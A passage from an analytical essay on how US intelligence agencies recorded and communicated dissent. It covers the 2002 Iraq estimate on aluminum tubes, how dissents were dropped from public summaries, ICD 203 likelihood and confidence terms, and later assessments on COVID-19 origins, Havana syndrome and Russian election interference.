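More testing made the dispute worse. In January 2003 the CIA reported that the tubes were strong enough to spin at 90,000 revolutions per minute. A corrected report in May showed that only one of 31 tests had reached that speed without visible damage to the tube, and that test had lasted 65 minutes. The tubes that contractors spun to failure broke at 96,000 to 100,100 revolutions per minute, and Energy wanted a margin of about 20 percent above the operating speed because real rotors run continuously for years. The CIA had not consulted Energy's experts about the tests because, its centrifuge analyst explained,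 "we were trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove."

### What the Iraq Survey Group found

After the invasion, the US-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country and questioned Iraqi scientists and officials. In *Nuclear*, a chapter of its final report, the group concluded that Saddam had ended the nuclear program in 1991 and that Iraq's ability to restart it had progressively decayed. It found no evidence of a concerted effort to restart the program, and it concluded that Iraq's interest in the tubes was "best explained by its efforts to produce 81-mm rockets".

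The investigators also learned why the specifications were so tight. The rockets were inaccurate, and in 2000 an Iraqi committee tried to fix this by making them more uniform. It decided that the mass of the rocket tubes could vary by only 30 grams, which required more exact diameters. The lead production engineer then made another tolerance twice as tight as necessary to be sure the tubes would pass the military's inspection. Engineers could go to prison if they could not repay the cost of rejected parts. The tubes also needed a protective coating and careful packing because an earlier batch from Germany had corroded outdoors.

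Some facts did not fit the explanation that the tubes were for rockets. Iraq's older drawings allowed looser tolerances. In mid-2002 Iraq began trying to make its own tubes. These were less precise, but late that year the same production engineer said that using them would not affect the rocket's performance, and the army approved the looser design in January 2003. Yet Iraq was still negotiating with a Syrian company for high-precision tubes when the war began. A foreign government also reported that someone had asked a potential supplier about 84 mm tubes, which would not have fit the rocket launcher. The investigators could not establish that Iraq was behind the request.

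The Iraq Survey Group attributed Iraq's continued search for precise tubes to bureaucratic momentum, fear of senior officials and the country's limited ability to make them. It also noted that Iraq already had 500 tons of 120 mm shafts in the same alloy, from which it could have made wider and therefore better rotors.

Much of this account comes from Iraqi officials who had reasons to deny a nuclear purpose and who sometimes contradicted each other. But the evidence that the tubes matched the rocket does not depend on their testimony, since inspectors had seen the older tubes in 1996. The rocket explanation is therefore much better, though it leaves a few details unexplained. INR was closer to the truth than the majority, but it also believed Iraq had more nuclear activity than the investigators could find.

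### The same conclusion for different reasons

The WMD Commission reported each agency's position on the two main nuclear questions. The agencies were the CIA, Energy, INR, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA).

| Agency | Were the tubes for centrifuges? | Was Iraq rebuilding its nuclear program? |
|---|---|---|
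| CIA | Yes | Yes |
| DIA | Yes | Yes |
| NSA | Yes | Yes |
| NGA | Yes | Yes |
| Energy | Probably not | Yes |
| INR | Probably not | No compelling case |

Five agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program and one dissented, but only four of the six judged that the tubes were for centrifuges. A reader who knew only the first count would overestimate the support for the main conclusion, because one of the five agencies rejected the evidence about the tubes that the other four found compelling.

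Energy relied instead on Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and balancing machines, its efforts to keep its nuclear scientists together, activity at suspect sites, and reports that it was seeking uranium in Africa. The other agencies gave the African reports little weight, and INR called the claims "highly dubious". Energy reasoned, perhaps correctly, that any secret attempt to buy uranium would be a significant sign of a weapons program, but nobody had confirmed that Iraq had made one.

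The WMD Commission thought the evidence other than the tubes was not persuasive, and it called Energy's position flawed. The National Intelligence Officer had questioned Energy about its logic at the drafting meeting but still did not fully understand it. An Energy analyst who took part later said nobody had put political pressure on the department, but conceded that it "didn't want to come out before the war and say" that Iraq was not rebuilding the program. If so, Energy may have agreed with the majority partly because disagreeing would have been awkward.

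An agency's reasons also determine which new facts should change its mind. If the tubes turned out to be for rockets, the four agencies that had relied on them would have to reconsider, but Energy would not. Energy would have to reconsider if the uranium reports turned out to be false, which would make little difference to the others. Both soon happened. In March 2003 the IAEA reported finding no evidence that the tubes were for anything but rockets. In early April the CIA withdrew its main reports on African uranium, which rested on forged documents.

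Readers of the Key Judgments could learn from the parenthesis that Energy rejected the tubes as evidence, but not what evidence it relied on instead. They also couldn't tell from the phrase "most agencies" which agencies were in the majority or whether those agencies knew anything about centrifuges.

### Why four agencies were not four votes

Agreement among several agencies is good evidence only if they reached their views separately. Suppose, for illustration, that each agency gets questions like this right 70 percent of the time and a reader starts out undecided. If four agencies independently give the same answer, the odds that they are right are (0.7/0.3)⁴, or about 30 to 1. If three of them adopted the first one's analysis, the odds are 0.7/0.3, or a little better than 2 to 1.

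The agreement about the tubes was closer to the second case. In August 2001 a DIA background paper called the CIA's presentation "very compelling" and repeated its incorrect figure of 2.8 mm for the wall thickness of Zippe's rotor. The estimate gave the same figure a year later. Two agencies that had each studied Zippe's work would be unlikely to make the same mistake, so the shared error shows that the DIA took at least part of its analysis from the CIA.

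The NSA and NGA sided with the CIA and DIA at the drafting meeting. Their support probably added little evidence, because the NSA specializes in intercepted communications and the NGA in imagery, and the WMD Commission judged that neither had been much help on the nuclear question.

The Army center contributed a separate judgment, but it had not read Energy's work and knew of Energy's position only through the CIA and DIA, which strongly disagreed with that position. In September 2002 the CIA also asked outside contractors for their opinion and gave them a stack of its own material and the Army center's analysis. The contractors endorsed the centrifuge theory one day later, without discussing the material with any other agency.

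To save time, the National Intelligence Council's staff took most of the estimate's section on rebuilding the program from CIA and DIA papers, and the majority's case on the tubes from a CIA paper of that September. Dissenters could add their objections, but they were responding to text their opponents had written.

The two dissents on the tubes were not fully independent either. INR explicitly accepted the judgment of Energy's technical experts. It added its own observations, including the very large number of tubes, how Iraq had tested them and Iraq's unusual lack of secrecy in buying them. Still, the four-to-two split largely reflected a disagreement between the CIA's centrifuge analyst and Energy's specialists. Energy officials said most of those specialists rejected the CIA's analysis.

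### The judgments that nobody disputed

No agency dissented in the Key Judgments from the claim that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. The agencies made this claim with high confidence, but had only moderate confidence in their nuclear forecast. They thought Iraq probably had at least 100 metric tons of chemical agents, and possibly as much as 500, though they admitted having little specific information about the stockpile. The Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq's capability had been "essentially destroyed in 1991".

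The biological judgment also depended on a shared source. Earlier estimates had concluded that Iraq could have biological weapons, and the 2002 estimate said it did. The main reason for the change was an Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, who made up an account of mobile factories for producing biological agents. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and would not let the Americans meet him. The DIA circulated almost 100 reports of his claims, so the agencies seemed to have a great deal of new information, but nearly all their information about the factories came from him.

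Agencies may have lacked the knowledge to object. Energy could dispute the claim about the tubes because it employed centrifuge specialists and had the tubes' measurements, and the Air Force could judge what a small aircraft could be used for. No agency had a separate source to check the claims about mobile factories, which turned out to be false. Three dissents are too few to prove a pattern, but they suggest that an agency is more likely to dissent when it has its own means of checking a claim. An estimate can therefore be unanimous and badly wrong when no agency can check its claims.

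Analysts can also disagree with a judgment without registering a dissent. An INR analyst told the Senate committee that he had not accepted the majority's judgment about the drones. When the staff asked why he had not joined the Air Force's dissent, he said it was "probably an example of the speed of the process".

### How much the hurry mattered

The National Intelligence Officer testified that the estimate took three weeks (four by other accounts), when most take months. *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's 2004 report, quotes several analysts who thought the pace had harmed the estimate. A Department of Energy analyst complained that "lots of good scientific debate did not occur". A senior INR analyst said that even a two-day meeting was too short to examine the reasoning behind a text that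 covered all of Iraq's weapons, its military doctrine and terrorism.

The Key Judgments stated as plain fact that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. CIA analysts said they would have preferred to begin that statement with "we judge that" or "we assess that". Another CIA analyst regretted that the estimate said without qualification that Iraq was "vigorously" seeking uranium. INR's objection to the uranium claim ended up by accident in its dissent on the tubes, 60 pages later, where someone who read only the uranium passage would have missed it. The committee partly blamed the rush to produce the estimate for this mistake.

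But the committee concluded that the shortage of time had caused none of the estimate's fundamental analytical flaws. Most of the analysts said their basic judgments would have been the same with more time, and one from Energy thought the result was fair because the department "got our position in there" about the tubes. The WMD Commission was slightly more sympathetic, allowing that time pressure might have hampered the usual review.

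The committee's view is more convincing for the tubes. Analysts had been arguing about them for almost a year and a half, which gave them plenty of time to compare evidence. Between July 2001 and July 2002 the CIA produced at least nine more reports on the tubes, but most went only to senior policymakers, and analysts at other agencies could not read them. George Tenet, the director, testified that he did not know about the dispute until mid-September 2002. The Army center did not attend the drafting meeting and left the DIA to represent it, so Energy's analysts could not ask the government's rocket experts why they had ruled out a rocket with exactly the same dimensions.

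Both inquiries concluded that the agencies could have determined before the war what the tubes were for. The Senate committee found that the information already available indicated they were for rockets, and it agreed with INR that there was no compelling case that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. The WMD Commission called the purpose of the tubes a largely technical question on which the critical facts were "known or knowable". It found no evidence of political pressure on the analysts and blamed their unwillingness to test an assumption most of them shared. By March 2005 the CIA's analysts agreed that the tubes had most likely been for rockets, but the agency had still not published a correction.

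## How dissents disappear from summaries and public versions

A dissent can fail because the reader never sees it, or because the reader sees it and acts no differently. Better placement and wording help only with the first problem. Both problems arose with the Iraq estimate. It was more than 90 pages long, so many readers relied on something shorter, such as the Key Judgments, a one-page summary for the president, or an unclassified white paper for the public.

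### The Key Judgments

Some of the three dissents in the Key Judgments were easier to find than others. The Department of Energy's objection came straight after the claim about the tubes, and the Air Force's dissent followed two points about how Iraqi drones might threaten the United States. A note in the first paragraph directed readers to INR's view, but that was at the end, after everything on chemical weapons, biological weapons, missiles and terrorism. The Parliament of Australia's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* reprints the text and underlines the words that were missing from the public version.

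The full arguments about the tubes were in the body, on pages 81 to 85, as in Kent's precedent for long footnotes. Some of the majority's own doubts were also hard to find. The agencies stated twice that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program before admitting, on page 13, that they knew even less about it than before the 1991 Gulf War. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* notes that the estimate was almost twice as long as average. The commission thought the length encouraged people to rely on the Key Judgments and gave the impression that plenty of evidence supported them.

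The dissents fared differently in the three shorter versions:

| Dissent | Key Judgments (secret) | President's Summary (secret) | White paper (public) |
|---|---|---|---|
| INR: no compelling case that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program | INR named, at the end | INR named, in a few words | Only "most analysts" |
| Energy and INR: tubes probably not for centrifuges | Both named | Both named | "Some believe", no names |
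| Air Force: drones not mainly for chemical or biological attack | Air Force named | Not publicly known | Only "most analysts" |

### The white paper

The public version began as a separate project. In May 2002, after a White House meeting, the office of the CIA's deputy director asked for an unclassified paper on Iraq's weapons. An analyst finished an early draft that month, and Prados's *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings* describes another from July. The paper was older than the estimate it supposedly summarized, which senators did not request until September. By then the National Intelligence Council's staff had decided the paper's own summary was weak, so they replaced it with a declassified version of the estimate's Key Judgments.

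The result was the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002). It reached Congress on October 4, a week before the Senate voted on the war, according to Northern Nevada Business Weekly's *Bush Speech Overstated Iraq Report; al-Qaida Link Wasn't Definite*. Several sentences had changed on the way ("BW" stands for biological warfare):

| Classified Key Judgments | White paper |
|---|---|
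| "We judge that Iraq has continued its weapons of mass destruction (WMD) programs" | "Iraq has continued its weapons of mass destruction (WMD) programs" |
| "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production of" four named chemical agents | "Baghdad has begun renewed production of chemical warfare agents" |
| "We judge Iraq has some lethal and incapacitating BW agents" | "Iraq has some lethal and incapacitating BW agents" |
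| "we assess that Saddam does not yet have nuclear weapons" | "Saddam probably does not yet have nuclear weapons" |

The Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004) counts five key findings that lost the words "we judge" or "we assess". The list of confidence levels also disappeared, along with the admission that the agencies had "little specific information" on Iraq's chemical stockpile.

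The National Intelligence Officer who supervised the white paper told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that he had removed "we" only for style. He didn't know which part of the government would publish the paper, so readers might not know who "we" were. He also thought the heading "Key Judgments" made clear that everything under it was a judgment. His account is believable because he advised the analyst in May to avoid "we", long before there was an estimate to distort.

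But the staff could have expressed doubt without using "we". A 1998 white paper on the same subject had done so with phrases such as "the evidence strongly suggests". The 2002 staff also did so at least twice, replacing "we assess" with "probably" in the sentence about Saddam's lack of nuclear weapons and in another about chemical warheads. Elsewhere they deleted "we assess" without replacing it.

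Senator Jay Rockefeller, the committee's vice chairman, complained that the changes all went "in one direction, toward a more dangerous scenario", which fits the changes to expressions of doubt better than the changes as a whole. The Carnegie Endowment also found omissions that made the public version less alarming, such as the omission of a claim that Iraq had probably developed genetically engineered biological agents. Someone also added the words "potentially against the US Homeland" to the sentence on biological agents. A committee aide quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* said that neither George Tenet, the director, nor the Council's acting chairman could explain who had added them.

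The staff cut INR's dissent on the nuclear program and the note that directed readers to it. They also cut the Air Force's dissent about the new drone. The classified text called the drone "probably intended to deliver biological warfare agent", and the white paper attributes this view to "most analysts", so a careful reader could guess that somebody disagreed, but not who or why.

The public version covers the dispute about the tubes in one sentence, which says that most "intelligence specialists" thought they were for centrifuges but "some believe" they were for conventional weapons. The classified text had referred to "most agencies". The new wording suggests that only a few individuals disagreed, but the Department of Energy and INR had both rejected the centrifuge theory. The Senate committee pointed out that the four agencies that analyzed intelligence of every kind were evenly split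 on the tubes.

Council officials said they never mentioned disagreements between agencies in unclassified papers, because doing so might help a foreign government choose a cover story. If Iraq learned that an American agency believed the tubes were for rockets, Iraq could give that explanation even if it was false. This is a poor reason for leaving out Energy's name. Iraq could already read in the white paper that some American specialists believed the tubes were for conventional weapons, and it had declared its rocket tubes to inspectors.

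Secrecy was a better reason for omitting the judgments about when Saddam might use his weapons. In *Letter to Senator Graham from CIA Director George J. Tenet*, Tenet explained that he did not want to give Saddam "a blueprint of our intelligence capabilities and shortcomings". But the omission also kept readers from learning that the agencies thought Saddam was unlikely to attack the United States unless he feared an attack that threatened his regime. Tenet agreed to declassify some of this material when Senator Bob Graham, chairman of the intelligence committee, asked for it.

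The main failure for the public was that two of the dissents were missing and the third was anonymous. The White House released the Key Judgments with the dissenters' names on July 18, 2003, four months after the invasion began.

### What members of Congress read

Every member of Congress could read the classified estimate before the vote, as could aides with security clearances. Few did, though nobody knows exactly how many. In 2004 the Washington Post, citing congressional aides responsible for the classified material, reported that no more than six senators and a handful of House members had read beyond the five-page summary. Three years later, journalists contacted the senators who had voted. The Hill's *Few senators read Iraq NIE report* reports that 22 said they had read the whole estimate, while the offices of 38 said they had not or could not recall. Most of the others did not reply.

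The intelligence committee told The Hill that it had no record of who had read the estimate. A former senior staffer was certain that fewer than ten had. Jackson, in *U.S. Intelligence on WMDs in Iraq*, suspects that the figure of 22 is too high, because by 2007 it was embarrassing for a senator to admit not having read it. That seems right, but even 22 would be less than a quarter of the Senate.

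These numbers are weaker evidence about dissents than they appear, because a senator who read only the five pages of Key Judgments would still have seen all three dissents, though not the detailed arguments. In September 2002 the CIA, Energy and INR had also each presented their views of the tubes to the relevant congressional committees. Members who relied on the white paper or on administration briefings were the most likely to miss the dissents. John Kerry, who voted for the war, said he had read the summary but not the full report because senior officials had briefed him personally and he "got it from them straight".

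Senators who read the full text reached different conclusions. Graham found it "pocked with dissent, conditions, [and] minority opinions" and voted against the war, as did Patrick Leahy, who had also read it. Joseph Biden, who said he had read it, voted for the war. Pat Roberts read it and concluded that Iraq had the weapons. That was a fair reading of the estimate, because no agency had dissented in the Key Judgments on chemical or biological weapons.

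We can't tell from these cases how many votes the full text would have changed, because senators who already doubted the case for war may have been more willing to read its 90 pages. Russ Feingold saw only a draft, but he said the briefings alone had left him unconvinced. Some members of Congress probably never saw the dissents, and others saw them and still voted for the war.

### What the president and his advisers read

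The WMD Commission saw a limited selection of the items on Iraq in the President's Daily Brief. It found that these items were too brief to leave much room for doubt and that their headlines left "no room at all". Some headlines were more alarming than the text beneath them. Some items used information from a source whom the Defense Intelligence Agency had identified as a fabricator months earlier. Others cited several sources for information that came mostly from one.

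Repetition made this worse, and the commission described a "daily drumbeat" of reports that seemed to confirm each other even when they all came from the same source. When an official asked a question about a report, the answer often became another report, so one person's interest could make a subject look more important to everyone else. The commission thought officials who had been reading these reports for months may have read more certainty into the estimate than its authors intended.

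This is plausible but hard to check, because the White House refused to show the daily briefs to the Senate committee. The committee said it therefore could not fully determine whether policymakers had properly received the agencies' judgments.

The one-page President's Summary of the estimate did include the dissent about the tubes. After the majority's view, it stated that INR and Energy "believe that the tubes more likely are intended for conventional weapon uses". The WMD Commission quoted this sentence in its endnotes in 2005. *What Bush Was Told About Iraq* (Waas, 2006) reported that Tenet handed the page to President Bush in early October 2002 and that Bush read it in his presence. Waas relied on unnamed officials for this account, but the wording of the dissent can be checked in the Commission's endnotes.

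INR's other dissent lost some of its meaning when it was shortened. The Key Judgments described "at least a limited effort" to maintain and acquire nuclear capabilities, which became "at most, a limited Iraqi nuclear reconstitution effort" in the President's Summary. A reader of the summary could easily conclude that INR agreed Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program and disputed only the size of the effort.

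The CIA also told senior officials about the dispute over the tubes many times. A memorandum of November 2001 mentioned "divergent views", and the agency kept reporting the split after the estimate came out. In January 2003 it sent another memorandum to Vice President Cheney, National Security Adviser Condoleezza Rice and dozens of others. According to Waas, it covered the views of INR, Energy and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

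The CIA was not consistent, however. Its paper of August 1, 2002 mentioned that it had considered other uses for the tubes, but not that other agencies disagreed with its conclusion. Its talking points for a meeting of top officials later that month described the tubes as "destined for a gas centrifuge program". Officials often learned of the dissent from the CIA, the agency that most firmly rejected it, and when the CIA did report the rocket theory after the estimate, it added that this was probably an Iraqi cover story.

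### The speeches

Some of the firmest public statements came before the estimate was finished. Barstow, Broad and Gerth (2004) reported in *How the White House Embraced Disputed Arms Intelligence* that Cheney told Wyoming Republicans in September 2002 that the tubes were "irrefutable evidence" of a nuclear program. On September 12 Bush told the United Nations that Iraq had tried to buy tubes "used to enrich uranium for a nuclear weapon".

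Bush's speech in Cincinnati on October 7 is more revealing because he gave it less than a week after receiving the President's Summary. He told the country that Iraq had tried to buy tubes and other equipment "needed for gas centrifuges", and did not mention that two agencies disagreed. He also warned that Iraq was exploring ways to use drones against the United States. In July 2003 Rice said that if there were any doubts about the intelligence behind the estimate, nobody had communicated them to the president, the vice president or her. She was wrong about the tubes if Bush had read the one-page President's Summary, which noted the disagreement.

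For the president and his senior advisers, the evidence therefore points to the second failure, at least on the tubes. The dissent reached them and made no visible difference to what most of them said in public. It may have affected their private thinking, but the WMD Commission had no authority to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence. Bush was entitled to side with most of the agencies, but he presented their view as fact when the dissent gave him good reason to say that some experts disputed it. Crail reports in *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe* that a later Senate investigation compared officials' speeches with the intelligence and found no support in it for several specific claims about Iraq's weapons.

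Judgments the agencies agreed on did not necessarily have more influence. In January 2003 Bush received the summary of another estimate, in which the agencies unanimously judged that Saddam was unlikely to attack the United States unless a war threatened his regime or he wanted revenge for a war. INR dissented only to say that an attack was unlikely even in those cases. Later that month, in his State of the Union address, Bush said that trusting Saddam's "sanity and restraint" was not an option. He could reasonably want to guard against an unlikely attack, but he did not say that the agencies considered it unlikely.

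Secretary of State Colin Powell did mention the disagreement about the tubes when he spoke to the United Nations on February 5, 2003. Rice later said this was Powell's own decision, and noted that his department had an intelligence arm that "happened to hold that view".

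## Disagreement about probability and about confidence

The dissents on Iraq's tubes and drones were about what was true. Agencies can also agree on a conclusion but differ over how likely it is, or over how well the evidence supports it. Suppose the president asks whether a country will test a long-range missile this year. If the CIA thinks a test is likely and the DIA thinks it unlikely, they disagree about the conclusion. If the NSA thinks a test is almost certain, it agrees with the CIA's conclusion but gives it a higher probability. If INR also thinks a test is likely, but relies on one defector while the CIA has photographs of the launch site, the two agencies differ only in their confidence.

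Real disagreements can be harder to classify as being about probability or about confidence. INR objected that the evidence for the nuclear judgment on Iraq was weak, which is an objection about confidence, but it expressed that objection by refusing to accept the conclusion.

### Seven bands of probability

The rules for expressing likelihood and confidence are in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), the ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Analysts who describe a likelihood in words must use one of two sets of terms, and each term stands for a range of percentages:

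| Term | Alternative term | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The numbers were an improvement on the 2007 estimate on Iran, which had a similar scale of seven terms, evenly spaced along a line, but no percentages. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, complained that "remote" on that scale could mean one in ten, one in a hundred or one in a million. "Remote" can no longer mean one in ten, but no term now covers a one-in-a-million chance. "Unlikely" covers everything from 20 to 45 percent, and many practical questions would have opposite answers at the two ends of that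 range.

Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist, and Richard Zeckhauser, an economist, would rather have analysts give a single number than a range. They argue that a range always implies a single number. Imagine two urns of 100 marbles each, one with 40 red marbles and the other with 80. You win a prize if you draw a red marble, but you can't tell the urns apart. Your chance of winning is 60 percent, the average of 40 and 80. If you bet as though it were lower, you are treating the urn with fewer red marbles as the more likely one, without any reason to. In the same way, an analyst who says "between 40 and 80 percent", and finds no part of that range more plausible than another, has said 60 percent less clearly.

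The usual objection to numerical probabilities is that they look more scientific than they are. Friedman and Zeckhauser answer that the number describes what the analyst believes, and that analysts can say separately how firm the belief is. Their argument is convincing when the choice is between acting and not acting today but, as they acknowledge, it doesn't settle whether to wait and find out more.

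Analysts may also have a reason to avoid stating likelihoods. In an earlier paper, *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence* (2012), the same two scholars criticized the common idea of judging analysts by their "batting average". Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 60 percent chance that Syria's president will survive the year. If she simply predicts that he will, and earns a point for being right, she can expect 0.6 points. If she instead reports probabilities of 60 and 40 percent, and earns 0.6 or 0.4 points depending on what happens, she can expect only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 points, so she scores better on average by sounding certain.

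In *The World Is More Uncertain than You Think* (2025), Friedman analyzed more than 60,000 probability judgments by national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners, and found that the officials were "overwhelmingly overconfident". Two minutes of training significantly improved their performance.

### Why confidence gets its own sentence

To avoid confusion, ICD 203 forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, as in "We assess with low confidence that an attack is very likely." A reader may take "low confidence" as a correction to "very likely" and conclude that the chance of an attack is about even.

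Senior officials confuse the two scales as well. James Clapper, the director who signed the directive, described estimates of the chance that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, as percentages "of confidence". The 2002 estimate expressed "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing its weapons programs. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2018) points out that this could have meant that the chance was 90 percent, or that most analysts agreed it was 60 percent.

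The rule can prevent some misreadings, but a separate sentence doesn't help much if readers don't know what "confidence" measures. Friedman and Zeckhauser think the word covers three different things:

- **Reliability of the evidence.** An analyst who gives a candidate a 50 percent chance may have studied the race closely and found it even, or may know nothing about it.
- **Range of reasonable opinion.** Climate scientists can base their forecasts on detailed simulations and still get substantially different results, because they use different models.
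- **Responsiveness to new information.** An estimate may rest on thin evidence and still be unlikely to change soon, because nobody can collect anything better.

ICD 203 defines confidence mostly in the first sense, by the logic and evidence behind a judgment. Friedman and Zeckhauser's more basic objection is that confidence of this kind shouldn't change how an official rates a gamble. A 60 percent chance of success has the same expected result whether the analysts' confidence is low or high. Officials need to know how far the estimate might move, and how soon, so they can decide whether to wait.

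President Bush's decision about a Syrian nuclear reactor in 2007 is a good test of this argument. Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, was virtually certain that the reactor was part of a weapons program. But the CIA couldn't find the other parts of such a program, so he gave Bush that judgment with low confidence. By Hayden's account, Bush replied that his policy of preemption required an imminent threat, that low confidence made a strike very hard to justify, and that the United States would not attack.

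Bush treated the weakness of the evidence as a reason in itself. Friedman and Zeckhauser accept that this can be legitimate, since a government that uses force may have to show others its grounds, much as a court needs more than a hunch to convict. They add that the reactor was years away from producing material for a bomb, so little would be lost by waiting. "Low confidence" was a poor summary of these considerations because it left out how much time Bush had.

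Friedman and Zeckhauser also tested whether officials notice the differences. In August 2016 they gave 223 students at the National War College, most of them mid-career American officers and civilian officials, three imaginary decisions, such as whether to raid a compound where rebels might be holding hostages. They randomly varied the probability and each of the three kinds of confidence, and all four affected the answers. Responsiveness mattered most, as it should, when the students said whether they wanted more information before deciding.

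When the analysts in the scenario said that further study was unlikely to change their view, officials still wanted to wait if the analysts disagreed. Their average support for gathering more information was 5.0 on a seven-point scale, against 4.3 when the analysts mostly agreed. Friedman and Zeckhauser consider this a sensible way to handle uncertainty, but it could also lead officials to wait for an answer that nobody expects to get. The officials were answering a survey, so the size of the effect in a real crisis is unknown.

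### The origins of COVID-19

The agencies have published their positions on the origin of COVID-19 more than once, so readers can follow the disagreement over time. Like the papers on Havana syndrome and Russia discussed below, these publications were not NIEs, but the agencies reported their differences in a similar way.

| Most likely origin | August 2021 | June 2023 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
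| Infected animal | National Intelligence Council and four agencies, low confidence | Council and four agencies | Council and four agencies |
| Laboratory-associated incident | One agency, moderate confidence | Energy, FBI | Energy, FBI, CIA (CIA with low confidence) |
| Undecided | Three agencies | CIA and one other | Apparently one agency |

The first list comes from the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Updated Assessment on COVID-19 Origins* (2021). All the agencies considered both an animal origin and a laboratory origin plausible. At the three undecided agencies, some analysts favored an animal origin, some favored a laboratory origin, and some thought the two equally likely. The assessment mentioned this split, which a list by agency would have hidden.

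Its wording was less careful. The summary reported that most agencies "assess with low confidence that SARS-CoV-2 probably was not genetically engineered", which combines the two scales in one sentence. The body left out "probably". The summary also said that Chinese officials did not know about the virus before the outbreak, while the body said they "probably" did not. Someone who read only the summary could therefore come away with different likelihoods from someone who read only the body.

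The paper also explained that plausible arguments for the opposing hypothesis had lowered confidence levels. But a plausible rival hypothesis makes the favored one less likely, so "low confidence" partly expressed a judgment about likelihood.

A declassified ODNI report (2023) named the Department of Energy and the FBI as the agencies that favored a laboratory incident, "although for different reasons", which it didn't give. Its public list also had no confidence levels, so readers could not tell how strongly the additional agency held its view.

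In January 2025 the CIA joined them, with low confidence (Klepper, 2025, *CIA now believes COVID most likely originated from a lab*). The change did not come from new intelligence, according to *CIA backs COVID lab leak theory* (Lang and Keppler, 2025). The Biden administration and the previous CIA director had asked for the review, and the new director, John Ratcliffe, released it.

The move from "undecided" to "laboratory, with low confidence" might represent a change of only a few percentage points, but it raises the number of agencies on the laboratory side from two to three. This move made headlines, although it came without new intelligence. A National Intelligence Council memo from the same month recorded changes that a count of agencies would not show. U.S. Right To Know's *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study* reports that, according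 to the memo, two unnamed agencies had changed their confidence in some judgments because of new reporting. Those changes stayed secret for over a year, until the memo's release in 2026.

In June 2026 the director's office published *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*, which treats the laboratory origin as a fact. In it Tulsi Gabbard, the departing director, accuses Anthony Fauci, the former head of the government's infectious disease institute, of manipulating the agencies' assessments with the help of career intelligence officials. Fauci has previously denied wrongdoing (South Asian Herald, *Gabbard releases declassified COVID origin files reigniting lab leak debate*). The Washington Times (2026) reported that the released records show officials considered Fauci as an outside reviewer and rejected him.

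The announcement lists no agency positions, so a reader could easily think the agencies now agreed. They were still divided, according to The Statesman's *Tulsi Gabbard releases declassified COVID-19 files alleging Fauci shaped virus-origin assessments*. The article also describes complaints of career setbacks and pressure against dissenting views, and says Gabbard referred some of these complaints to the inspector general. If the complaints are accurate, the earlier lists may have understated the disagreement.

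### Havana syndrome

Since 2016 American diplomats and intelligence officers, at first in Havana, have reported sudden headaches, dizziness and other symptoms that some of them attribute to a foreign weapon. In March 2023 seven agencies gave their views on whether a foreign adversary was responsible. Five called it "very unlikely", with moderate or moderate-to-high confidence, and two called it "unlikely", with low confidence. In ICD 203, "very unlikely" means 5 to 20 percent and "unlikely" means 20 to 45 percent.

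In ODNI's *Updated Assessment of Anomalous Health Incidents, as of December 2024*, which drew on newer information, five agencies still thought foreign responsibility very unlikely. One now saw a roughly even chance that a foreign actor had used a novel weapon or prototype against a small number of people. Another saw a roughly even chance that a foreign actor had developed such a device, but thought it unlikely that anyone had used it in the reported incidents. A list of probabilities is useful only if every agency has answered the same question. The last two agencies gave odds on different things, so it would be wrong to count them as two agencies at 50 percent.

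### Russia and the 2016 election

In January 2017 the CIA, the FBI and the NSA published an assessment of Russian interference in the previous year's presidential election. All three judged that Vladimir Putin and the Russian government had "aspired to help" Donald Trump's chances of winning. The CIA and the FBI had high confidence in this judgment and the NSA had moderate confidence. Admiral Michael Rogers, who ran the NSA, later told senators that this was an honest difference of opinion, and that the judgment rested on fewer kinds of sources than the paper's other judgments.

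The agencies disagreed only about confidence. The NSA accepted the conclusion, so it had nothing to dissent from. Readers still learned which judgment had the weakest support, but not how likely any of the agencies thought that judgment was to be true.

The judgment has been in dispute ever since. The Senate Intelligence Committee, under a Republican chairman, reviewed the assessment in 2020 and found it sound. It heard no evidence of political pressure on the analysts, and considered the difference in confidence reasonable and openly debated. A CIA review that Ratcliffe released in July 2025 was more critical. It found that the agencies had rushed the work and that their heads had been unusually involved. It also found that the evidence did not justify high confidence about Putin's wish to help Trump, though it did not conclude that the judgment was false.

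Gabbard went much further that month, accusing Obama administration officials of manufacturing intelligence to undermine Trump. She also released a report by Republican staff of the House Intelligence Committee, which argued that the judgment about Trump rested on poor evidence. Barack Obama's office called her allegations bizarre. John Brennan, a former CIA director, and James Clapper, a former director of national intelligence, defended the assessment.

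The narrower criticism is easier to assess than the charge of a plot. The CIA's and the Senate's reviews are both compatible with the NSA's position, published in 2017, that the judgment was reasonable but deserved only moderate confidence. But the CIA review disclosed that two senior CIA managers responsible for Russia had urged Brennan to leave the judgment out. Readers in 2017 could not know this, because the assessment gave one confidence level for the whole CIA.

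### Averaging the answers

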